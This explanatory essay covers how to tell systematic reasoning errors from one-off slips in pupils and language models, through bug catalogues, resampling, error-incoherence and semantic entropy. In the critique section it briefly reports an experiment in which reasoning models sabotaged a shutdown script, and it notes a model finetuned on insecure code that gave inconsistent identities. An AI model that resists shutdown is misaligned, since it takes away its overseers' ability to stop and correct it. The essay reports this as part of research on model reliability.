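# Telling systematic reasoning errors from one-off execution errors in learned systems

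## What makes an error systematic

A learned system is one that picked up a skill from examples or practice, such as a child at school or a neural network trained on text. Its wrong answers can come from a faulty method applied faithfully or from a one-time slip in carrying out a sound method. Researchers have collected both kinds of error in people since at least the 1920s, and the same problem of telling them apart now arises with language models, the networks behind chatbots.

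Column subtraction shows the difference between a systematic error and a one-off error. One pupil works out 52 − 38 and writes 26 because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column (8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2). Another pupil borrows correctly, turning the 2 into 12 and the 5 into 4, but writes 15 where his working gives 14. Anyone who knows the first pupil's method can predict that she will answer 57 for 81 − 38. Nobody could have predicted the second pupil's 15, and if he does the problem again he will probably get it right.

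A procedure is the sequence of operations a system uses to get from input to answer, whether or not anyone designed it. A systematic error comes from a flawed procedure and recurs across a describable class of inputs. For the first pupil, the class is every subtraction in which some column has the smaller digit on top. An execution slip is an isolated failure in applying a correct procedure.

The subtraction example comes from real classrooms. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) worked from several thousand pupils' tests, which they had analyzed with diagnostic programs called BUGGY and DEBUGGY. They called a precisely defined faulty variant of a procedure a bug, and they said a pupil had one only if it reproduced every digit of the pupil's answers on an entire test. Nearly all the bugs they found were small departures from the correct method. They proposed that a pupil who lacks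 the rule for borrowing gets stuck at 2 − 8 and improvises. She may swap the digits (and answer 26), write a zero in the column (20), or give up on the problem, so one gap in the procedure can produce several different bugs.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Retries and checks work well against slips. If a system slips on one run in twenty, and the slips are independent, a majority of three runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. The first pupil, given three tries, answers 26 each time, which makes the wrong answer look confirmed. She needs teaching, as a network with a flawed procedure needs retraining. Otherwise, someone has to restrict which problems she is given. That can work well, since she is reliable on every subtraction that needs no borrowing, such as 58 − 32, and a teacher who has identified the bug knows which of her answers to trust.

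Linguists and psychologists drew similar distinctions earlier. Chomsky (1965), in *Methodological Preliminaries*, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of the language in concrete situations. He described an ideal speaker who is never affected by distraction or limited memory. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, such as when a driver sets out for the fish shop but follows the familiar road home. Norman left errors of decision-making and problem solving out of his classification. Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls such errors mistakes, meaning that the action goes as planned but the plan is inadequate. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for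 a patient with kidney trouble makes a mistake.

None of these matches the present distinction exactly. Chomsky's performance errors could be "random or characteristic", so some of them have a pattern. Reason insists that slips do too. For example, train drivers who normally meet a green signal at a certain point on the line occasionally see a red one there as green. The psychologists' definition of a slip also depends on intention. We can ask a driver what he intended, but an intention is hard to locate in a network. For networks, it seems safer to define both kinds of error by procedure and recurrence rather than by intention.

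### Recurrence on one input, and a rule across many

People use "systematic" to mean either that an error recurs when the same input is repeated or that errors on different inputs follow one rule. A system's errors can have either property without the other.

| | Errors on different inputs follow one rule | Errors on different inputs follow no rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The error returns on the same input** | A stable flawed procedure: the pupil who takes smaller from larger answers 26 to 52 − 38 every time, and 57 to 81 − 38 | A fixed but isolated error: a pupil has learned that 7 × 8 is 54 and repeats it, though 7 × 7 and 6 × 8 come out right |
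| **The error comes and goes on the same input** | An unreliable component: a carry goes missing in 30% of the cases that need it, so 47 + 38 gives sometimes 85 and sometimes 75 | A true slip: 15 for 14, once |

A pupil who has learned 7 × 8 as 54 will give that answer every time, so an investigator who only repeats the question will mistake the error for a deep flaw, when correcting a single fact would fix it. How isolated the error looks depends on which problems the investigator checks. The same pupil will answer 134 to 17 × 8, because that problem uses 7 × 8, and in a set of long multiplications the one wrong fact will cause errors in problems that seem to have little in common.

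The unreliable carry is easy to mistake for carelessness, because 47 + 38 still comes out right seven times in ten. But the failures occur only in additions that need a carry, and they occur more often when there are more carries. If each carry fails independently, an addition with two carries goes wrong 51% of the time and one with three about 66%. The error is systematic because it recurs across a describable class of problems, even though no particular instance is sure to recur. Brown and VanLehn allowed for something similar, which they called "unstable but systematic errors". On their account, a pupil without the borrowing rule could swap the digits on Monday and write a zero on Tuesday because of the same gap in her procedure.

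An error that looks random may follow a rule nobody has found. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote that language models' errors come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around topics, so that a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Their opinion essay, which has no measurements, also mentions failures with a fairly clear rule: models tend to guess familiar place names when the question concerns more exotic ones, and some lose track of facts from the middle of long documents. "Seemingly random" is probably a fair description of how the errors strike a user, but it is weak evidence of how many are slips.

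### How a language model arrives at an answer

Whether a language model repeats an error depends partly on a setting that the user controls. A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text.

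The temperature is a number that controls how much the lower-scoring tokens get a chance. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model can follow "52 − 38 =" with only two tokens, 14 and 15, and 14 scores one point higher. The model writes 14 in 88% of runs at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 100%. People call this limit running a model without randomness.

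A model run at temperature 0 repeats even its one-off errors, because without random sampling the same input yields the same output. (Tiny rounding differences on parallel hardware can sometimes break this repetition, but nobody should rely on them.) Suppose that, for one wording of a subtraction question, the model scores the wrong answer, 15, slightly above the correct answer, 14, for reasons that don't apply to any other subtraction. At temperature 0 it will answer 15 every time. This repetition shows only that the model is deterministic, not that the error is systematic. At a higher temperature the answers would split almost evenly between 14 and 15, and a small change of wording might make the error disappear.

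A slip in a language model can therefore come from an unlucky sample, or from a near-tie that an irrelevant detail of the input tipped the wrong way. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025), a philosophical comparison of human and machine programming, attributes the variability of models' output to the sampling algorithm. That explanation seems incomplete, because the algorithm samples from probabilities that the network computed. If the network scores 14 and 15 almost equally, that is a weakness in the network, and sampling only exposes it. The paper's example of a consistent failure is clearer. If a script corrupted the training data by replacing every `cout`, the usual output command in C++, with Python's `print`, a model might learn that `print` is standard C++. It would then write faulty programs consistently, even at a lower temperature.

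Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input, before it outputs a token. They are roughly comparable to a pupil's mental working, except that researchers can record and alter them. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that many models write before their answer. The model samples this text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad draw can make the final answer wrong. If the trace contains "12 − 8 = 5" and the model continues correctly from there, it arrives at 15 after only one wrong step. The trace is also output, and may not accurately record what the activations did.

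### Why answers alone never settle the procedure

A pupil answers 306 − 8 with 302 instead of 298. Two bugs in Brown and VanLehn's catalogue would produce this answer. She may take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, or only when she would otherwise have to borrow across a zero. The problem 52 − 38 can distinguish the two, since the first bug gives 26 and the second gives the correct 14. But even many problems may not always single out one procedure.

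The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that a person's past answers cannot establish which rule she was following, an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose someone who has never worked with numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. By that standard she should have answered 5, and all her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. Testing her on larger numbers would not settle the question, because any finite set of answers fits infinitely many functions, including versions of quus that depart from addition only beyond the largest numbers tested.

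A single wrong answer does not show whether the error is systematic. Suppose someone answers 28 to 19 + 19. They may have been adding and dropped the carry, or they may have correctly computed a different function, addition without carrying. A teacher can call 28 wrong in either case because the teacher set the task, but an investigator needs to know whether the person made a slip in a sound procedure or followed a flawed one as usual.

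One response, proposed by the philosopher Jared Warren in 2020, is that what a person means by "plus" depends on how she is stably disposed to answer in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, when she is neither drunk nor exhausted. The encyclopedia includes the objection that a person could have that disposition and still mean some relative of quus, in which case her usual answers would be wrong. A majority rule also has a practical problem in diagnosis, because a flaw that appears only when the pupil borrows across a zero affects a small minority of subtractions, and the rule would classify all of those errors as slips.

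David Lewis offered a different answer in 1983. He argued that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because it does one thing with small numbers and another with big ones. Critics object that a speaker knows what she means by "plus" without weighing up which hypothesis is simpler. They may well be right about a speaker's knowledge of her own meaning, but the objection has much less force against an investigator, who has to infer the rule from outside. Brown and VanLehn in effect shared Lewis's preference for simpler rules. They defined an error as systematic if some procedure produces it. Taken literally, this definition covers every error, since a list of the pupil's answers is a kind of procedure. Their criterion excludes some errors because they also required one bug to account for a whole test and ruled out algorithms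 that expert diagnosticians would consider absurd.

A rule inferred from observed cases can fail to hold for new ones. Kripke granted that the quus hypothesis, that someone who seems to be adding is following a rule that matches addition only for numbers below some limit, is "absolutely wild" when the subject is a person. It is less wild for a network trained only on short numbers, where it is normal to check whether behaviour changes beyond some length.

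Inspecting a machine's internals helps, but it does not solve the puzzle. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, explains how Kripke extended the argument to physical computers. An apparent breakdown might be the normal operation of a machine that computes some other function, so we can call it a breakdown only if we have already decided which function the machine computes. Philosophers of computing disagree about whether computational errors are a distinct kind of error. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, treats them as a special kind of malfunction, while Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, recognises only hardware problems and programming errors. On Dewhurst's view, every wrong answer from a trained network on working hardware would presumably be a programming error, with training in the programmer's place. That description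 is tenable, but it puts the 26 and the 15 in the same category.

Kripke's sceptic compares single functions, but a network may have no single procedure for a task. Some models appear to do arithmetic with many small heuristics, each of which covers some of the inputs. "The procedure" then means whatever description predicts the network's answers on a given class of problems, and the same network can have a sound procedure for one class and a flawed one for a similar class. Whether an error counts as systematic therefore also depends on how finely one divides the problems. If a heuristic fails only when the number being subtracted ends in 7, its errors look like occasional slips in a test of two-digit subtraction, but they look systematic when the problems are sorted by that number's last digit.

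## Asking the same question many times

The easiest way to investigate a wrong answer is to ask the question again. Resampling means running the same model on the same input many times, with a different random seed each time and no record of earlier attempts in the input. It requires no access to activations, so it works even on a model that an investigator can reach only through a company's website. If a model is asked for 52 − 38 and answers 15 once and 14 in nineteen other runs, the 15 was probably a slip. If it answers 26 all twenty times, retrying is pointless and the investigator should look for a cause.

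Many cases fall in between, and the number of runs limits what anyone can conclude. An answer that a model gives in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 runs. Chance also affects whether an error meets a strict definition of a repeated error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all agree in meaning with the wrong answer that the model gives without randomness. If a model gives that wrong answer in 90% of runs, the error would meet this definition only about a fifth of the time.

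How consistently an error repeats depends on the sampling settings as well as the network, because a lower temperature makes the same network choose its top-scoring tokens more often. An investigator should resample at the settings people use, and never at temperature 0, where every error repeats.

### Bias and variance, step by step

Counting answers is enough for one question. To compare models over hundreds of questions, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the bias-variance decomposition, a standard statistical tool. It splits a system's error into the part that remains in its average answer (bias) and the part that comes from its answers differing between runs (variance). Statisticians traditionally estimate the two by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed and varied only what happens when it runs.

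The squared-error version, which statisticians call the Brier score, is the easiest to follow. Take a question with options A to D whose correct answer is B. Write the correct answer as a list with a 1 in B's place, $y = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, and write each run's answer $f_r$ in the same way, so that a run answering A becomes $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Then average the lists from all $R$ runs to get $\bar f$. The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, and the variance is the mean squared distance from the individual runs to their average:

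$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\lVert y - f_r\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y - \bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\lVert f_r - \bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The two parts add up exactly to the error, because the runs' deviations from their own average sum to zero.

Suppose the correct answer is B, but a model answers A in 90% of runs and B in 10%. Its average answer is $(0.9, 0.1, 0, 0)$, so its squared bias is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$. The squared distance from the average is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ for a run that answers A and 1.62 for a run that answers B. The variance is therefore $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 1.62 = 0.18$, and the total error is 1.80.

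Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, one adds up the variances and the errors before dividing, so the questions with the most error count the most:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

For the model that mostly answers A, it is 0.18/1.80, or 0.10. Here is the same calculation for other patterns of answers to that question:

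| Answers over many runs (B is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| A 30%, B 25%, C 25%, D 20% | 0.755 | 0.745 | about 0.50 |
| 25% each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B 90%, A 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

A pure guesser scores 0.5 on this version, not 1, because its average answer is spread evenly over the options, which is far from correct. Only a model that is usually right can score close to 1. If a model always gives either the correct answer or the same wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of runs it gets right.

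Most of the paper's multiple-choice results use a different version, which measures distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\text{error} = D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f_r)\big]$$

Here Hägele and colleagues compute $\bar f$ by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, they add $10^{-12}$ to each probability before rescaling. With those settings and single-letter answers, the pure guesser scores about 0.93 instead of 0.5. A model that answers B in 60% of runs and A in the rest scores over 0.99 instead of 0.60. They report qualitatively similar trends across the different versions, but values from different versions are not directly comparable.

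For the commercial models, the team asked for a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so that a model could express doubt. Under this format, a model that assigns 25% to every option in every run counts as perfectly consistent. Its answers have no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0, even though those probabilities express only uncertainty.

The calculation also assumes that the answer key is right. If the key wrongly lists C, a model that correctly answers B every time will appear to have a large, perfectly consistent bias.

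### How error-incoherence changes with length and size

Hägele and colleagues did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3, all of which can write a reasoning trace before they answer. These were frontier models in summer 2025, according to the revised blog post on the paper. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so the exact values are probably out of date even if the patterns still hold.

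The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about how an AI system would respond to situations such as being shut down. The team collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, it placed ten different sets of worked examples before each question and ran each set three times, so the variance includes the effect of the examples as well as chance in sampling. A check with 100 samples from o3-mini found that the estimates stabilized at around 30 samples when averaged over all the questions. On a single question, further samples could still produce rare answers.

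They also tested the models on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems in which a model edits code and automatic tests check the result. Each run produces a list of passed and failed tests, which they compared with a list of all passes. Suppose a problem has four tests. If every run fails the same test, the error is all bias. If each run fails one test at random, the squared bias is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so the error-incoherence is 0.75.

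The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning from the models. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions a model took. The relationship between reasoning length and error-incoherence was almost the same for Qwen3 models of different sizes, although the larger ones were more accurate. In one example, which the team chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected.

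Questions that take longer are also harder, so the team made a second comparison between runs of the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but about the same accuracy.

Model size had a less uniform effect. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose with size, though the team calls this trend noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. The team repeated the test with two other model families and again found a rise on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma3, but not for Llama3.

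The team also looked for the same effect in a setting they could control completely. They used an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, to generate 20,000 sequences of steps on a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then trained small networks, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to predict each next step. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The team concludes that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. But these networks ran at temperature 0, so the variance must come from the 4,096 different starting points, whereas the resampling experiments measure variance across repeated runs of the same input.

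Finally, the team tested whether averaging removes variance. They drew 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question, averaged the stated probabilities in groups of $E$ samples, and compared the group averages. For groups of up to 32 samples, variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and bias stayed the same. This is expected for independent samples, so the result mainly confirms that the runs behaved independently.

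Consider the two wrong-answering models from the worked example, with their answers averaged in groups of 32. The model that spreads its answers over all four options would have a variance of about 0.023, but its squared bias would still be 0.755. Its error-incoherence would drop from 0.50 to 0.03, and an observer who saw only the averages would see a system that is consistently unsure. The error of the model that answers A in 90% of runs would fall only from 1.80 to about 1.63. Majority voting has the same limit. Averaging is also often impossible for a system acting in the world, because it can't take back the actions of its earlier attempts.

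### What the critics dispute

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the total error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores almost 1, while a broken program that always returns the same wrong answer scores 0. In the comments, one of the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken program. But he thought the model with the tiny bias would still be much better to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from run to run.

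That may be right about the model as a whole, but it is less reassuring about individual questions. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to 5 of 1,000 questions, and gives one particular wrong answer to each of the other 995 in a tenth of its runs. Its error-incoherence in the squared-error version is 0.86. Someone who saw only that number might expect retries to fix nearly everything, and would have no reason to look for the five questions that retries can never fix. It seems better to report bias and variance separately for each question.

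The critics also disliked the original paper's use of the word "incoherence" on its own. Readers took it to mean that a model lacks stable goals or contradicts itself, but a high share of variance implies neither. The authors agreed that the word had caused confusion. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

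The dispute over model size is harder to settle. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the abstract emphasizes results selectively, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. With Gemma3, for example, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. A "Hot Mess" author replied that the balance depends on how the experiments are weighted, and the revised blog post describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

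Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. The arithmetic of the ratio suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model improves from 60% to 90% correct on a question with only one competing wrong answer. Two of its runs now disagree 18% of the time instead of 48%, so it has become more consistent in the ordinary sense. Yet its error-incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.90, because nearly all the remaining error is variance. An increase in error-incoherence with model size may therefore mean only that larger models are right more often, so it isn't evidence that they are more erratic.

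The result on reasoning length holds up better, at least as a correlation. One critic argued that even the comparison within each question fails to isolate the effect of length. On many questions, short reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while long reasoning can lead to more. Longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The paper's own results give this doubt some support. When the team increased the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the variance, we would expect error-incoherence to rise. It seems more likely that runs get longer when the model is already having difficulty.

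Another critic suspects that the variance combines several kinds of failure. In a long task, a model may lose track of something it read near the start, fail to look up an easily available fact, or have all the relevant facts and weigh them badly. He predicted that lost context accounts for most of the increase in variance with task length. He proposed testing this, but didn't do so, by rerunning failed tasks with the lost information put back into the input just before the decision that went wrong. If the model then decides correctly, the earlier failure came from lost context. The proposal is plausible, and a positive result would matter because a model that predictably loses early information in long tasks has a systematic flaw, even though its individual errors vary.

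Graham and colleagues point out that a model's answers can vary without any error, because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They cite an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. Researchers later found that the resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, so different runs had apparently interpreted the unclear instruction in different ways.

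To reduce both causes, they wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clear answers, and sampled each model 20 times per question. Another language model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and took the same position in all 20 samples on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models that other researchers had trained further on narrow material, such as insecure code, were much less consistent. The model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

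Graham and colleagues designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, so they do not conclude that the leading models are coherent. Their results do suggest that some of the variation in other studies came from the questions.

### Measuring disagreement without an answer key

Measuring bias and variance requires a known correct answer, which a user deciding whether to trust a new answer doesn't have. Open-ended answers are also harder to compare, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. For example, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" should not count as disagreement.

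Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses both problems. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect some of the false answers that language models give. The method draws several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. To do the grouping, it uses a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and it puts two answers together if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

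$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$. If ten answers to a question about Australia's capital contain six versions of Canberra, three of Sydney and one of Melbourne, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten mean Canberra, it is 0.

According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens, in both short and long answers. This makes sense because a model can assign similar probabilities to several ways of beginning a sentence even when they all lead to the same meaning. Semantic entropy works without retraining the model, but it requires several runs for every question.

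But the entropy is also 0 if all ten answers mean Sydney. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly targeted only what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run would probably produce something else. Their method isn't meant to catch an answer that is wrong in the same way every time. The review's advice that agreement makes an answer more trustworthy is reasonable on average, but it fails for these errors.

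*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, reached 0.55 to 0.60 on the four models tested. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, reached 0.80 to 0.94 on the same models. So the activations contained information about correctness that the variation among answers did not.

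The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. TruthfulQA pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and a probe examines one answer, which the researchers supply to the model. Semantic entropy normally has one value per question, so it is the same for both answers. The probes also learned from answers people had labelled correct or incorrect, while semantic entropy uses no labels.

The advantage is also specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a detector based on its activations. When Cho and colleagues trained a detector on TruthfulQA alone, it did little better than guessing on the other sets, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Still, investigators most need help with misconceptions, because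 a model that has learned a popular falsehood will repeat it with little variation.

### One question at a time

All these measures treat each question separately. The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger and the pupil who has learned that 7 × 8 is 54 would both score 0 on entropy and on error-incoherence, although one has a flawed procedure and the other a single wrong fact. Asking the same questions more times would not distinguish them, because each pupil would keep giving the same answer.

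An unreliable component causes the opposite confusion by making systematic errors look like frequent slips in a sound procedure. For example, a model that drops 30% of its carries has an error-incoherence of 0.70 on 47 + 38 in the squared-error version. Its errors are systematic because they occur only in additions with a carry.

Adding more questions doesn't help, because the formula sums bias and variance without recording which question each came from. Suppose a model gives a fixed wrong answer to 20 questions out of 100. If all 20 are subtractions that need borrowing, they probably share a cause. If they are scattered over history, chemistry and arithmetic, they may be 20 unrelated gaps in what the model learned. Both cases have the same error-incoherence, and every wrong answer has the same semantic entropy. An investigator has to compare the questions and predict which new ones the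 model will get wrong to tell the two cases apart.

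## Varying the question and fitting a rule to the wrong answers

Suppose a model gets 20 subtraction problems wrong. To find out whether the errors share a cause, an investigator can guess a flawed procedure, work out the answer it would produce for each problem, and check whether the model gave those answers.

A researcher starts from one failure, such as a wrong answer to a subtraction problem, and writes related problems that each change one thing, such as adding a third column or removing the need to borrow. Next, she lists the flawed rules that could have produced the original error and writes down the exact answer each rule gives to every new problem. The most useful problems are those for which the rules give different answers. She then tests the system on the problems, counts how many of its wrong answers match each rule, and compares that count with the number of matches expected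 from random slips.

### Predicting the digits

The method comes from research on schoolchildren. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain pupils' mistakes as well as find them. They wrote out the correct procedure in formal notation, made a small change such as deleting one rule, and ran the altered procedure on the same test. If its answers matched the pupil's, the change described the pupil's bug.

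VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a pupil who answers 78 to 306 − 138, where the correct answer is 168. His diagnosis is that she leaves out the step that changes the zero to a nine when borrowing across it. She takes one from the 3 to turn the 6 into 16, finds that the tens digit is still zero, and borrows from the hundreds again. She gets 16 − 8 = 8 and 10 − 3 = 7, with nothing left in the hundreds. The same bug predicts that she will answer 98 to 305 − 117. The broader diagnosis that she hasn't learned to borrow across a zero predicts only that she will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. If she writes 98, that is much stronger evidence of the bug than another wrong answer would be, because a slip could have produced so many other numbers.

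The same pupil answers 24 to 34 − 14 and 244 to 251 − 47, though neither problem contains a zero. VanLehn attributes these answers to a second bug, in which the pupil writes the repeated digit instead of 0 when the two digits in a column are equal. In 251 − 47, the tens column becomes 4 − 4 after she borrows, so she writes 4. An investigator who tried only one rule at a time might have dismissed both errors as slips.

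The test also has to include problems that can expose the bug. In a sample of 375 pupils with bugs, six always borrowed from the leftmost column. VanLehn traced this to lessons that introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, in which the leftmost column is also the correct one. These pupils get 65 − 19 right, so a two-column test would never reveal the bug, but they answer 166 to 365 − 109 instead of 256. The lessons fit a rule of always borrowing from the tens column equally well, but VanLehn knew of no pupil who did that. Long experience with children let him leave such rules off his list. Nobody has comparable experience with the rules networks might learn, so it is probably wise to keep strange candidates for longer.

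BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, made this search automatic, and DEBUGGY found 76 different subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. But VanLehn reports that the bugs were often unstable, appearing and disappearing over short periods, often without any teaching in between and sometimes in the middle of a test. Repair Theory had predicted that pupils would switch between bugs, and VanLehn writes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that his 1982 study confirmed this.

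Results in algebra were similar. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* found that a relatively large number of bugs were unstable and that stable bugs were infrequent. Diagnoses were more stable under rule-space analysis, which classifies students by the skills they seem to have mastered. A coarser description of an error may therefore be more stable than an exact one but predict less.

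Orey and Burton (John Burton, not the Richard Burton who worked on BUGGY) wrote in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that the subtraction programs failed to diagnose about 50% of children. Instability is only one possible cause, since a program can also fail because a pupil makes many slips or because her bug is missing from the catalogue.

### Comparing the fit with chance

Suppose a pupil attempts 20 subtractions that need borrowing and gets 14 wrong. Twelve of the wrong answers are what she would get by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, as in 52 − 38 = 26. Could slips have produced so many matches?

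Assume that a slip happens to match the rule's answer one time in ten, and that the slips are independent. The probability of 12 or more matches among 14 errors is then

$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{14} \binom{14}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{\,14-k} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-11}$$

Most of this comes from the term for exactly 12 matches, $91 \times 0.1^{12} \times 0.9^{2}$, where 91 is the number of ways to choose which 12 of the 14 errors match.

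The one-in-ten match rate is an assumption, and the right rate depends on the rule, because slips tend to fall near the correct answer. A rule that predicts answers one digit away from correct will match far more slips than a rule that predicts 26 where the answer is 14. In this example the conclusion holds for almost any rate. If slips matched three times in ten, the probability would be about 1 in 40,000, and even if they matched half the time it would be only 0.6%. With four errors instead of 14, the conclusion could depend on the rate chosen.

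The calculation also assumes that the problems are independent. If most of the 20 are near-copies of 52 − 38, one memorized wrong answer could account for many of the matches, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence for the rule.

The six correct answers also need an explanation. The rule predicts an error on all 20 problems, so it matches the pupil's answer on only 12 of them. She doesn't have this bug by the strict standard of Brown and VanLehn, who required a bug to account for a whole test. The calculation shows that her errors are not random, but it doesn't show how often she follows the rule. She may switch between borrowing and swapping the digits, or the six problems may have something in common. Perhaps all six have a top number below 40, and she learned to borrow with small numbers.

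That last idea shows how easily an investigator can extend a rule to fit the data. Her rule fits better once she adds "but only when the top number is 40 or more", but she could have improved the fit with any other feature the six problems happened to share. Brown and VanLehn say they described the bugs in their catalogue in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find. They chose it so as not to miss any bugs, but a sufficiently flexible language can describe any set of answers.

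The number of candidate rules matters a lot when there are few errors. Suppose a pupil makes only three errors, all slips, and each rule again has a one-in-ten chance of matching each of them. Any one rule then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all three. With DEBUGGY's 76 bugs, the chance that at least one fits all three is about 7% if the rules match independently. If the investigator also tries the 2,850 possible pairs of bugs, and each pair makes its own predictions, the chance that some pair fits is about 94%. Real rules overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but finding a pair of bugs that explains three errors is still weak evidence. In the example with 14 errors, the search hardly matters, because even 76 times $7.5 \times 10^{-11}$ is tiny.

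The remedy is to choose the rule, write down its predictions, and then test them on problems that weren't used to choose it. Only one rule is then being tested, so three matches out of three really would be a 1-in-1,000 coincidence. The new set should include problems such as 58 − 32, which a pupil following the rule would get right. Otherwise a pupil who is bad at subtraction may appear to be following the rule.

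### Long addition in language models

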